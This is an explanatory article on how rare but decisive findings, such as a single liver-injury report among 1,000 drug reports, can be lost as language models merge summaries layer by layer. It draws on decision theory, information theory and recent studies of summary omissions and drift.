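# Preserving rare decisive evidence and minority findings through successive summarization layers

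## What are layered summaries, and when does one finding decide a question?

A layered summary is a summary of other summaries. A person or program sorts documents into groups, summarizes each group, then groups and summarizes those summaries, repeating the process until one text remains. Large organizations have long passed information upward in roughly this way. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it too, sometimes with collections too large for anyone to read in full.

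Layered summaries are meant to spare decision-makers from reading the source documents, so whoever decides from the final summary normally hasn't read them. This is a problem when only one document in a thousand contains the fact that should settle the question, because the decision-maker learns of it only if every summary along the way kept it. The writers of the early summaries often had no way of knowing which facts would matter to the decision.

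### Why summarize in stages?

People summarize in layers mostly because reading a long text takes so much time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had paid labelers read and summarize whole books. Reading a book took a labeler over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took more than another hour. That is over 50 times as long as a labeler needed for one small piece of the job when it was split into stages.

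Language models are also limited by their context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPT-3 models that Wu and colleagues used had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of print, while the books used for training averaged more than 100,000 words, so the models could only summarize a book piece by piece.

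OpenAI's alignment team also wanted the project to help with a problem in supervising language models. People train and check these models partly by rating their output, which stops working when the task is too big for the rater. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that summarizes an entire sub-field of science, where a person would need great expertise and a lot of time to judge the summary. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. One hope is that models can summarize the parts, and a person can then use those summaries to judge the whole. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), which announced the project, describes labelers rating book summaries with the help of chapter summaries written by a model, so they didn't have to read the book.

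A book is a convenient test of layered summaries because someone can read the whole book and check the summary against it. When nobody can read the whole corpus, the person reading the final summary has to trust the layer below it.

### How recursive summarization works

The procedure that Wu and colleagues used is simple enough to give in full.

1. A fixed program cuts the book into chunks of around 600 tokens, at chapter or section breaks where it can.
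2. The model summarizes each chunk in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries end to end, in order, and the model summarizes the result in at most 192 tokens.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries, the model condenses them into at most 384 tokens, and this step repeats until only one summary is left.

The same model does all the summarizing, since every step turns a longer text into a shorter one. The program also gives the model earlier summaries from the same level, as many as fit in the context window, so that it has the earlier plot when it summarizes a passage from the middle of a novel.

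An average book was divided into about 200 chunks. The next round had about 20 summaries, and two more rounds usually followed, so a detail in the text usually had to survive four summarizing steps. Each step was meant to shrink the text by a factor of five to ten. Two hundred chunks of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens, and the final summary had at most 384, less than 1/300 of the original length.

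Training also shaped what the model learned to keep. Labelers first wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and a second model learned to predict their preferences and supplied the reward for further training. Under the coverage guidelines, a summary lost marks for omitting something important and for including small details unnecessarily. That seems fair for a novel, but it assumes the labeler can tell at the time which details are small.

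The labelers also rated each summary only against its direct input. After the first round, that input was a set of summaries, so if the model had dropped an important event in an earlier round, a later summary could omit it and still get the top rating. Wu and colleagues recognized this problem and would have preferred to let raters check the original text, but said they decided against it because of short context windows and the added complexity.

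For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. On a seven-point scale, a little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a six and over 15% scored a five. On average, the model's summaries scored well below the labelers' own. Summaries of full books also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors building up from one level to the next.

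A side experiment comes closer to measuring loss. In it, a separate question-answering model answered questions about the story using the summaries instead of the book. It did better with the combined summaries from one level below the top than with the final summary (21.0 against 18.5 on a score of overlap with the correct answers). This is unsurprising because the lower level is longer, but it suggests that some answers in the lower-level summaries were missing from the final one.

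Wu and colleagues describe limitations that the method may never overcome. In a mystery, an early detail may prove important only because of later events, which the model isn't given when it summarizes the early chapter. A love affair or a grudge may develop through hints that are each too slight for a chapter summary, so a main theme of the book never reaches the final summary. Summarizing passages in isolation also causes mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

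Later users dropped the special training. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) describe the version now common, in which an ordinary model is prompted to summarize each chunk and then merge the summaries level by level. They worked on court records and novels that averaged well over 100,000 tokens. They worried mainly that merging can amplify hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the source. True statements that drop out are harder to catch than hallucinations, because they leave nothing in the summary to check.

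### Do long context windows make this unnecessary?

Most single books can now fit in a leading model's context window. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) puts these windows at up to a million tokens, which is nearly 500 times the size of GPT-3's and enough to hold a novel several times over.

Large collections are still too big for a model to read whole. A thousand documents of 10,000 tokens each contain ten million tokens. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built test collections of up to that size. For the larger ones, they had to use systems that search the collection or read it in chunks while updating a fixed-size set of notes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, the note-taking system answered 45% of questions correctly on collections of about a million tokens and 11% on the largest. Newer models would presumably do better.

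Even when a text fits in the window, the model may not use all of it. Models can now find a particular planted item almost routinely. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 96.3% on a test with eight hidden items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. But in *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 somewhat older models on a broader range of tasks and found that overall scores fell by 24.3% on average when the tests went up to a million tokens instead of stopping at 128,000. The steadiest model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 8.5%. The team left out open-ended summarization because they knew of no reliable way to score it, so these results are only indirect evidence about summaries.

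Qin and colleagues found that, in texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, extra length lowered scores by about 2.0 percentage points when the relevant passages were widely scattered and by about 1.1 when they were close together. They call the decline with scattered evidence sharp, though two points is a small drop. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) tested summarization directly in *Gavel*, using 12 leading models on legal cases that often ran past 100,000 tokens. The models omitted key information more often than they invented it, and they struggled most with rare and complex items such as settlements.

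Staged summarizing now also happens within a model's working session. When a long session outgrows the context window, the software condenses the earlier part and continues, which developers call compaction. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes this as the most popular general way of coping with long inputs. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra presents a new method for its coding tool that preserves and retrieves earlier context when the window fills up. Where plain compaction is still used, a session that has been compacted five times relies on a five-layer summary.

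### The vocabulary

The whole arrangement of groups and merges is a *summarization tree*. The source documents are its *leaves*, a *node* is a point where several texts are merged into one summary, and the *root* is the final summary. Wu and colleagues use "leaf" for the first summarizing task instead of the passage it works on, so their count is off by one from the count here. One round of merging is a *layer*, and a finding must get through every layer to reach the root. The *branching factor* is the number of texts that go into each node. Designers can choose between a few large merges and many small ones, and whether the choice affects which findings get through has to be tested.

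The *survival rate* is the probability that a finding present in a node's input is still stated in its output. It depends on both the finding and the summarizer, since the same model might nearly always keep a death but rarely keep a caveat about dosage. A finding counts as stated only if the output gives its specific content, so a sentence about "some safety concerns" does not state that a drug damaged someone's liver.

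The *judge* is the person or model that decides from the summary without reading all the sources. Every summary leaves out most of the material it summarizes, so a missing source fact counts as an *omission* only if the summary's purpose required it.

### Rare, salient and decisive

A *minority finding* is a result or view that few of the sources report. *Decisive evidence* is a finding whose presence or absence changes which decision is correct, given everything else known. People often run the two together, and mix both up with salience, which is how strongly something catches a reader's attention. Each can occur without the others. Take a regulator who must decide whether to approve a drug for patients over 70:

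- Rare only: one report in a thousand mentions, in a footnote, that its clinic kept the tablets in a blue cabinet. Nobody notices and nothing depends on it.
- Salient only: nearly every report says that the drug turns urine bright orange. Readers remember this for years, but it is harmless and has no bearing on approval.
- Decisive only: most of the reports say, in a dull line about recruitment, that they enrolled nobody over 70. The line is common and easy to skip, and without it the regulator would take the results to cover patients whom nobody had studied.

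A summarizer at a node can judge how striking a finding is and count how many of its input texts contain it. Judging whether the finding is decisive is harder, because that depends on the question and on documents in other parts of the tree. A finding can also become decisive or stop being decisive as other evidence comes in. A report of liver damage may be decisive when it is the only one, but once thirty other good reports describe the same damage, dropping any one of them doesn't change the regulator's decision. And if the drug turns out not to work, the regulator should refuse it with or without the liver finding.

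The definition concerns which decision is correct, which can differ from what persuades the person deciding. A moving story about one patient may change a regulator's mind without being a good reason to change it. Keeping everything rare would be a poor rule, because most minority findings are not decisive. Many are errors, flukes or local oddities, and a summary that kept them all would be about as long as its sources.

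### An invented example: 1,000 reports on one drug

We can compare remedies on the same numbers by using one constructed case. The drug and the reports in it are invented.

A regulator must approve or refuse a new drug based on 1,000 reports. Nobody has time to read them all, so a language model merges them ten at a time, producing 100 summaries, then 10, then one. In the terms above, the tree has 1,000 leaves, a branching factor of ten and three layers, and the regulator is a judge who reads only the root. Real trees, such as the ones for books, are less regular, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

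One well-designed report finds that the drug causes serious liver injury. The other 999 describe a useful drug and don't mention this injury. In this example, the finding is assumed to be decisive, so refusing the drug is right with it and approving the drug would be right without it. How severe and how likely the harm must be for that to hold depends on the probabilities and consequences involved. The finding may or may not be salient, since it could fill the report's first paragraph or sit in a table of side effects near the end. Either way, the report is first merged with nine others, none of which mentions liver injury.

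## What must a summary keep so that the final decision comes out right?

The language model that merges the liver report with nine others has to choose what to keep. One approach from decision theory is to prioritize each item in proportion to its *decision relevance*, which is the loss the regulator should expect from deciding without it.

Applying the rule takes numbers for how strongly each report bears on the question and for how bad each possible mistake would be.

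### One group of ten reports

Suppose for now that these ten reports are the only evidence, and that the drug is either safe or harmful. Before reading them, the regulator thinks both are equally likely, so the odds are 1:1. A report's *likelihood ratio* compares the probability of its result if the drug is safe with the probability if the drug is harmful. If the reports are independent, the regulator can multiply the odds by each ratio in turn.

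Nine of the reports favour safety by 2:1. Multiplied together, they give odds of 512:1 that the drug is safe. The tenth report, on liver injury, favours harm by 10,000:1. That brings the odds of safety to 512:10,000, or about 1:20, so the drug is probably harmful. A summarizer that drops only this report keeps 90% of the reports but reverses the conclusion. Dropping any one of the other nine would leave odds of about 1:39, and the regulator would still refuse approval.

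If approving a harmful drug causes a loss of 100 units and refusing a safe one causes a loss of 1, approval makes sense only when the odds of safety are better than 100:1. Given all ten reports, approving has an expected loss of about 95 units and refusing about 0.05. Leaving out the liver finding leads to approval, which adds about 95 units of expected loss, while leaving out any one of the other reports adds none. The exact losses hardly matter, because the omission reverses the decision as long as wrongly approving is between 1/20 and 512 times as bad as wrongly refusing.

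*Value of information* is the expected reduction in loss from learning something before deciding. It can be small even for a study that turns out to be vital. Suppose a harmful drug would produce this liver result half the time and a safe drug one time in 20,000. If the odds are 512:1 that the drug is safe, the regulator should expect to see the result in about one in a thousand such cases, so running the study is worth only about 0.1 units. That figure is right for deciding whether to pay for the study, but a summarizer already has the result, and the expected loss from dropping it is 95 units.

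A ratio of 10,000:1 also requires almost perfect trust in the report. Suppose the report has a chance *d* of being worthless, perhaps because someone mixed up the samples, and that a worthless report would show liver injury as often as a sound study of a harmful drug. The ratio in favour of harm is then 1 / (*d* + (1 − *d*)/10,000), which falls quickly as *d* grows.

| Chance the liver report is worthless | Its ratio in favour of harm | Odds of safe to harmful after ten reports | Right choice if both mistakes are equally bad | Right choice if wrong approval is 100 times worse |
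|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1:20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 909 | 1:1.8 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1% | 99 | 5:1 | Approve | Refuse |
| 10% | 10 | 51:1 | Approve | Refuse |
| 25% | 4 | 128:1 | Approve | Approve |

So the summary also needs the facts that bear on the report's reliability, such as how the researchers measured the injury and whether anyone repeated the study. The regulator can't tell from "One report found liver injury" which row of the table applies. The summary needs similar facts about the other nine reports, such as whether they used the same patients. If they all did, they might be worth 2:1 together instead of 512:1, and the odds would then be against the drug even if the liver report had a 10% chance of being worthless. Meta-analysts, who pool studies statistically, have formal methods for weighting them.

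In the full example of 1,000 reports, the liver finding can be decisive only if the other 999 contain very little evidence about liver injury, perhaps because the trials were too short for the damage to appear. If each of those 999 independently favoured safety by 2:1, multiplying their ratios would give a number with 301 digits, which no single report could overturn.

### When is it safe to leave something out?

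A summary is a *sufficient statistic* for a question if going back to the full data would not change your answer. In the group of ten, the combined ratio of 512:10,000 is sufficient for judging whether the drug is safe, provided that the individual ratios are right and the reports are independent. A node could pass up that one number, and the next node could multiply it by nine others, without losing any evidence about safety. But a doctor couldn't use the number to work out which patients to monitor.

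Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on the question. If nine of ten equal-sized batches of tablets contain 10 mg of a drug per tablet and the tenth contains 60 mg, the mean is 15 mg per tablet. Multiplying that mean by the number of tablets gives the total amount of the drug in stock. But ten batches of 15 mg tablets would have the same mean, so it can't show whether any batch exceeds a toxic limit of 50 mg per tablet. The maximum of 60 mg shows that at least one batch does, though it can't be used to calculate the stock.

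In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the condition under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision, every way of valuing the outcomes and every starting belief. This holds exactly when someone who has only the first source could produce the second from it by discarding or blurring information. A summary can therefore be as good as its sources but never better, if reading takes no time or effort. Two summaries of the same sources often can't be ranked this way. For example, nobody can calculate the maximum from the mean or the mean from the maximum, so each is better for some decision.

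Someone therefore has to specify what matters. Graves, Ning and Basu (2019) build that specification into their measure of loss in *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results*. Their example is a weather report that lists seven phenomena. A typhoon implies high winds, heavy rain and low visibility, so a short summary can mention the typhoon and omit those. It should still mention the high UV index, which readers would not infer from the typhoon.

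In the model, a summary states whether each of a few chosen events happened, and the reader infers the rest from how often the events occur together. Every meaning that the full report supports has a weight for its importance. The "semantic loss" of a summary is, on average,

sum over meanings of: weight × (1 − probability the reader gives that meaning after reading the summary).

Suppose "a study found liver injury" has a weight of 100 and "the drug turns urine orange" has a weight of 1. A reader might expect the liver finding for one drug in a thousand and orange urine for 95% of drugs of this type. The loss from omitting the liver finding is then 99.9, and the loss from omitting the urine colour is 0.05. The loss is greatest for important findings that are also rare, because the reader won't guess them. This calculation assumes that the reader doesn't know how the summarizer chooses and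 so infers nothing from an omission. A real regulator who reads a safety summary with no mention of liver injury may well conclude that there was none, which is worse than inferring nothing.

### Do summaries preserve decisions in practice?

A summary for judging the risk of pancreatic cancer should leave out a knee injury but include a history of smoking, even if the passage about smoking never mentions the pancreas. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, used cases like these to argue for choosing content by its relevance to a decision. They first trained a model to predict an outcome from the full text. They then picked sentences that led the model to nearly the same prediction, covered the range of views in the text, and didn't repeat each other.

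They tested this on 18,112 restaurants from the review site Yelp, where the task was to predict a restaurant's average rating after 50 reviews from the text of the first ten. The mean squared difference between the model's predictions from the summary and from all ten reviews was 0.0005, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the other methods, which included picking sentences at random. This result is partly circular because they used the same model to guide the choice of sentences and to evaluate them.

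A summary that is nearly sufficient for a model may be little help to people. Hsu and Tan gave people short summaries for two restaurants with equal early ratings and asked which would do better later. They were right 54.7% of the time with the decision-focused summaries and about half the time with the others, while the model scored 85.5% on the same pairs.

One could also judge summaries by how the decisions turn out. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had three experienced investors and three language models pick stocks using only a digest of the day's market news, which came from about 2,400 articles on average. With the morning summaries, between 34% and 49% of their predictions were right, and neither people nor models consistently beat chance. The summaries may not be to blame, because the full set of articles might not have predicted the day's prices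 either.

Comparing the decision made from a summary with the decision made from its full source avoids that problem. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts from large American companies. Two models read each text and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish. Their judgment changed for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls when they reread the original, and for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls when they read an ordinary summary about 4% as long. With longer summaries, judgments changed somewhat less often, but still much more often than on rereading.

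Much of the missing information was context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts, which made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the omitted context back to the summaries restored the original judgment in 37% of the filings where it had changed. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%. This is fairly good evidence that the missing caveats caused some of the changes. Asking the summarizing model to keep each point together with its caveats cut the share of filings with changed judgments to 21.2%, though the improvement on earnings calls was small.

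The comparison shows whether a summary preserved a decision, which isn't always the same as whether the decision was good. Lee and colleagues report that in a commercial forecasting product, predicted returns correlated 8.3% more strongly with actual returns when the system used their best summaries instead of the original documents.

The medical evidence is more mixed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports only weak correlations between standard quality scores for clinical summaries and the treatments chosen, and concludes that compression alone did not meaningfully influence decisions. However, if the harm came from a few summaries that left out something decisive, an average over ordinary summaries would barely show it.

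### What if nobody knows the question yet?

A summarizer can choose what to keep by its relevance to a decision only if it knows what the decision is. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that condenses a severe peanut allergy into "dietary preferences". When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the assistant no longer has the fact it needs. On one test of memory for long conversations, existing summary-based systems failed between 14.7% and 23.3% of questions because they lacked evidence that was in the full record. On a harder test, the figure reached almost 30%.

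Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, tested how well text shortened for one question serves later ones. A model scored each sentence in a short passage by whether a known question needed it, and the program kept the top-scoring quarter of the text. Compared with deleting sentences at random, this raised accuracy on the known question by 11.4 percentage points. It made no detectable difference on later questions overall, and it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on those whose evidence lay in entirely different sentences.

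The results were similar for written summaries. On later questions, summaries written for the known question did about as well as random deletion, or slightly worse, while general-purpose summaries beat random deletion by 7.6 to 10.9 points. On reports of clinical trials, however, selecting sentences for one claim also helped with later claims, even when the claims shared no evidence. Preparing for the wrong question may do less harm when the questions are similar, as a drug regulator's often would be.

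One approach is to write summaries that would serve any question fairly well. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the reader makes the best possible use of the summary, the error rate on any task the summarizer didn't know about lies between two bounds. Both depend on mutual information, which measures how much the summary reveals about its source. More mutual information lowers the upper bound on errors. But mutual information is an average, so rare facts barely affect it. A yes-or-no fact that is true of one document in a thousand carries about 0.011 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss, so a summarizer could drop every such fact and hardly change its score.

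Another approach is to list the likely questions in advance. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a schema that lists the fields every record must contain. The paper comes from a company that sells such a system. For drug reports, one field could be liver injury, with the options "found", "not found" and "not tested". Software can then flag an empty field as an error. This seems sensible for harms that regulators already look for, but it doesn't help with a harm that nobody thought to list, and it lets the system discard whatever falls outside the schema.

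The most general answer is to keep the original documents and return to them when necessary. Zhu and colleagues linked each summary to its source passages and trained a small model to decide when the summary wasn't enough. Their system answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% using summaries alone and 87.3% when it always consulted the originals. But the small model identified only 71.7% of the questions that needed the originals. A regulator who doesn't suspect liver injury would likewise have no reason to open that report.

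A system can also wait to decide which facts matter until later questions come in. *MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) keeps uncertain material in its original form and turns it into a stored fact only after repeated demand. It also multiplies a fact's score by 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of separate sources. A finding with one source scores zero, so the liver report could still turn up in a search of the originals but would never become a stored fact.

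### Findings that are decisive only together

Suppose one report finds that the drug blocks a liver enzyme, an effect that is harmless by itself. Another mentions that many patients over 70 take a heart medicine that only this enzyme can clear from the body. Together, these findings mean that the drug could poison older patients. Neither finding alone would change the decision, so a summarizer that scores findings one at a time would give both a zero.

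If two reports describe the same liver injury, a summarizer that scores each report by the effect of removing it would drop both, because removing either one alone still leaves the other.

The natural remedy is to score findings in sets. Hsu and Tan added sentences one at a time, judging each together with those already chosen. This handles duplicates fairly well but is less reliable for two findings that look useless separately and matter only together. Checking every pair among 1,000 reports instead would take 499,500 comparisons, and every group of three would take over 166 million.

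A summarization tree makes this harder. If the 1,000 reports are in random order, two particular reports have less than a 1% chance of landing in the same group of ten. About 90% of the time they aren't combined until the final merge, so two facts that each look pointless alone must both survive two layers first. Telling the summarizer to keep caveats with the points they qualify, as Lee and colleagues did, partly fixes this when both facts are in the same document.

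### Must the summarizer already know the answer?

Recognising a decisive finding seems to require much of the knowledge needed to make the decision. Hsu and Tan could train their model because they had the later ratings of thousands of restaurants, but a regulator doesn't have thousands of past drugs that raised the same question and for which the answer is now known. And if a trained model has never learned that a finding matters, a summary designed to reproduce the model's decisions may omit it.

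The model by Graves and colleagues has a similar requirement, since the best summary depends on how often each possible report occurs. They show that a summarizer can learn these frequencies from past reports, and that its average loss approaches the minimum as reports accumulate. This could take a very long time, because seven yes-or-no events allow 128 different reports and 20 allow over a million. Someone still has to supply the importance weights.

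The best reply is that it takes less knowledge to notice that a finding could change the decision than to make the decision. Suppose a first pass through the ten reports had missed the liver finding and put the odds of safety at 512:1, and that approval requires 100:1. The regulator's office could pass both figures down to every node. A node could then flag any finding that favours harm by more than about 5:1, because it could tip the decision, without working out whether the drug is safe. The node would still have to estimate the ratio from the text, and several weaker findings could tip the decision together, such as three that each favour harm by 2:1.

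Disagreement between summarizers is another clue that can be used without knowing the answer. Lee and colleagues had two models summarize the same document, then had a model check the differences against the source and choose the better-supported summary. Judgments still changed on 19.5% of filings and 19.9% of calls, not significantly better than when one model was asked to keep the caveats. Comparing summaries also can't reveal a finding that both omit.

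## How does a single contradicting finding disappear as summaries are merged?

The liver report can disappear without anyone making an obvious mistake. Most ways of losing it start with a habit that works well on ordinary material, such as giving the most space to what most sources agree on.

### Habits that work against a lone finding

Summarizers often treat repetition as a sign of importance. This is usually sensible, because if nine clinics independently report that a drug relieves pain, it probably does. But repetition only shows how well supported a claim is, and the regulator also needs to know how bad it would be to ignore it. A node that ranks claims by how many of its inputs contain them would open with "Patients improved in nine of ten reports" and put the liver injury last. The same could happen at every layer, because the finding would again appear in only one of ten inputs.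 (Oddly, if it did get through, it would look like one finding in ten by the final merge, instead of one in a thousand.)

The length limit then determines how many of the ranked findings the summary can include. A final summary of 300 words has less than a third of a word for each of the 1,000 reports, so a node over its limit may well cut "One trial found serious liver injury", which doesn't fit with the rest of the summary. Sometimes the end of a summary is cut off regardless of what it contains. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, through a running summary that a model kept rewriting. The fact was 40% of the way through the summary after session 8 and 93% of the way through after session 30. The next five rewrites each exceeded the word budget and lost between 159 and 630 words from the end, and the line about the brand was lost in these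 cuts.

A node also can't compare its odd finding with material in other branches. Suppose a report in a distant branch includes the sentence "Patients taking this drug need no routine blood tests." That sentence is alarming when read with the liver finding, because doctors would use blood tests to catch the damage early. When the two are read separately, the finding looks like a stray side effect and the lack of testing looks like a convenience for patients. They would usually first appear together at the final merge, and one or both may have been dropped by then.

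Even a node that receives both sides of a conflict may understate it. "Results were mostly positive, with some safety concerns" fairly reflects the balance of ten reports, but it doesn't tell the regulator what the concern is. The next node would merge that line with nine positive summaries and could write "Results were positive", which would seem to leave little out. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes this as a common failure, well known from summaries of opinions, in which the majority position dominates and the summary presents a consensus that doesn't exist. It also reports that some strong models, including GPT-5, can represent disagreement reasonably well, so better models may partly overcome this tendency.

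A finding can also stay in the summary but lose the details that gave it weight. "In a two-year trial of 6,000 patients with monthly blood tests, 30 developed serious liver injury" might become "one report mentions liver injury". Even a careful summarizer at the next layer could then reasonably drop it, since a single unexplained mention is weak evidence. Petrov and colleagues point out that the answers to later questions often depend on dull details such as exact values, units and whether a sentence contained a "not".

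The opposing evidence may also come to look stronger than it is. A summary can turn a six-week trial in which young adults tolerated a drug well into "the drug is safe". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are now old, and the test covered only one round of summarizing. In a tree of summaries, the next summary would start from the broadened claim.

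### Does the order of the reports matter?

Suppose the liver report is fifth in its group of ten. A model might describe the first and last reports in some detail and cover those in between with "Other reports had similar results."

Some measurements suggest that summaries favour the beginning of their source over the middle only slightly. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries' average similarity to the beginning was 0.828 to 0.860, compared with 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. They favoured the beginning over the middle by 5% or more in only about 4% to 8% of cases.

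In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (NAACL 2025), Wan, Vig and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what a summary says. They had models summarize sets of documents, mostly five or ten at a time, from six datasets. A program compared each summary sentence with every document and credited it to the one that supported it best. On four of the six datasets, the scores mostly formed a U shape, with sentences about the middle documents less faithful than those about the first and last.

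They then moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end, and the results were less consistent. Putting these documents in the middle changed GPT-4o's scores the most on average, by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the beginning and 3.2 for the end. But on both sets of scientific papers, scores were highest with the important material in the middle. On the dataset with 100 documents per summary, faithfulness was 84.6% with the important documents at the end and 62.7% with them at the beginning. So the order matters, but it would be hard to choose a safe place for the liver report in advance.

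Wan and colleagues also tested whether summarizing in stages would help. In hierarchical merging, GPT-4o merged summaries of the separate documents, either two at a time or all at once. In incremental updating, it went through the documents one by one and revised a single running summary. Both methods gave less faithful summaries than a plain prompt containing all the documents, on all five datasets in this part of the study. Incremental updating tended to focus on either the first document or the last. On three datasets, some of the documents in between apparently had no sentence of their own in the summary.

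This is a warning for anyone building a summarization tree, but it leaves many questions open. The documents fit in the model's context window, whereas 1,000 long reports would not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Wan and colleagues say they did not tune their prompts rigorously. More importantly, faithfulness concerns only what a summary includes, so a summary that never mentions liver injury can be perfectly faithful.

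However, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites earlier work in which staged methods handled complex material well, as long as the input was clearly organized. Drug reports might meet this condition because they tend to follow a standard layout.

### The data processing inequality

Once a layer has dropped a finding, later layers can't get it back from the text they have, however good the model is. Information theory has a general result to this effect, called the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the answer to the regulator's question, such as whether the drug seriously injures the liver. Let *X* be the 1,000 reports, and let *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ be the summaries at the three layers. Write *I*(*A*; *X*) for the mutual information between the answer and the reports. If each layer draws only on the layer below it, then

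*I*(*A*; *S*₃) ≤ *I*(*A*; *S*₂) ≤ *I*(*A*; *S*₁) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*).

Rewriting a text without adding outside information can't increase what it reveals about the answer. A model whose training data showed that similar drugs damage the liver could add a warning that the layer below had lost, but that warning would come from the training data, not the reports.

The inequality doesn't require a summary to lose information, because its two sides are equal whenever the summary keeps everything that bears on *A*. *ConCise* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that the early facts in a repeatedly rewritten summary steadily fade, and proposes notes that a system can add to but never rewrite. The fading may well happen, but the inequality doesn't prove that it must.

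The inequality also doesn't determine which information is lost. A final summary that gave only the liver trial's design and results would leave out nearly everything in the 1,000 reports but keep most of their evidence about liver injury, because in this example the other 999 contain very little on the subject. Another summary could describe the drug's benefits, dosage and price in detail and omit the one fact that should settle the decision. Both summaries are consistent with the inequality, so people have to measure how often the decisive evidence gets lost.

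### The odds over three layers

Suppose the liver finding has an 80% chance of surviving each merge. Its chance of surviving all three merges to reach the root is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For a 95% chance of reaching the root, it would need a chance of over 98% at each merge. Using fewer layers would help if the chance at each merge stayed the same, but it would mean merging more texts at once, which might lower that chance.

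The odds are worse for two findings that matter only when read together. If they start in different branches and each must survive two merges before they meet, both survive only 41% of the time, assuming the losses are independent.

The multiplication is valid as long as each rate is the chance of surviving that merge for a finding that has got that far. The weak part is using the same rate three times. A finding that is easy to miss in a table of side effects may be hard to drop once a summary has put it in the first sentence. It can also go the other way, if each rewrite makes the finding vaguer and easier to cut. With invented rates, the possibilities look like this:

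| What happens to the finding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Chance of reaching the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk at every merge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Often missed at first, then a headline | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Noticed at first, then watered down | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 |

In the second row, nearly all the risk of losing the finding comes from the first merge, so a regulator with limited time should check the lowest summaries against the reports. In the third row, most of the loss happens in later merges.

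An average survival rate can also mislead. Suppose a summarizer always keeps the same 80% of findings and drops the other 20%. The average rate at the first merge is 0.8, but 80% of the findings reach the root, rather than the 51% expected if each merge dropped findings at random. Running the summarizer again wouldn't recover the rest. If lone findings without much emphasis are mostly in that 20%, we can't infer much from a high average about whether the liver report will survive.

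### What happens when models rewrite text repeatedly?

Several researchers have passed a text down a chain of language models, with each model given only what the previous one wrote. None of the experiments below planted one rare finding among many reports that pointed the other way. Some measured only general drift in style or accuracy, and others counted how many ordinary facts or viewpoints survived. Because they used chains, the text also never had to share space in a summary with nine others, as it would in a tree that merges ten texts at a time.

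The experiment furthest from the regulator's problem is in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, by Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), who ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. The models were told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not whether the facts survived. Texts tended to drift towards a common level on each measure, most strongly for toxicity, which soon fell to almost nothing. The drift was stronger when the instructions left more freedom. Some changes appeared only after many steps. Reading difficulty, for example, could hold steady through one rewrite and then change dramatically, so testing a single merge may not show what happens over many layers of merging.

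In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changed under repeated translation. They took 150 short documents from each of three collections and had small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, translate them into another language and back 100 times. Another model checked how many statements in the result the original still supported. Accuracy fell little when the text went through French, but far more when it went through Thai. When the text went through four languages, with two models taking turns at random, the original supported only about 5% of the statements after ten rounds. In one Thai chain, a news item about a lorry driver's fine ended with a small car receiving compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

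Accuracy also fell steadily when the models only rephrased English text. It held up much better when the researchers set the output's randomness close to zero or gave stricter instructions. The models were weak by current standards, and they mostly distorted information, whereas the liver report is more likely to be left out entirely. Mohamed and colleagues warn that their material may not capture rare information.

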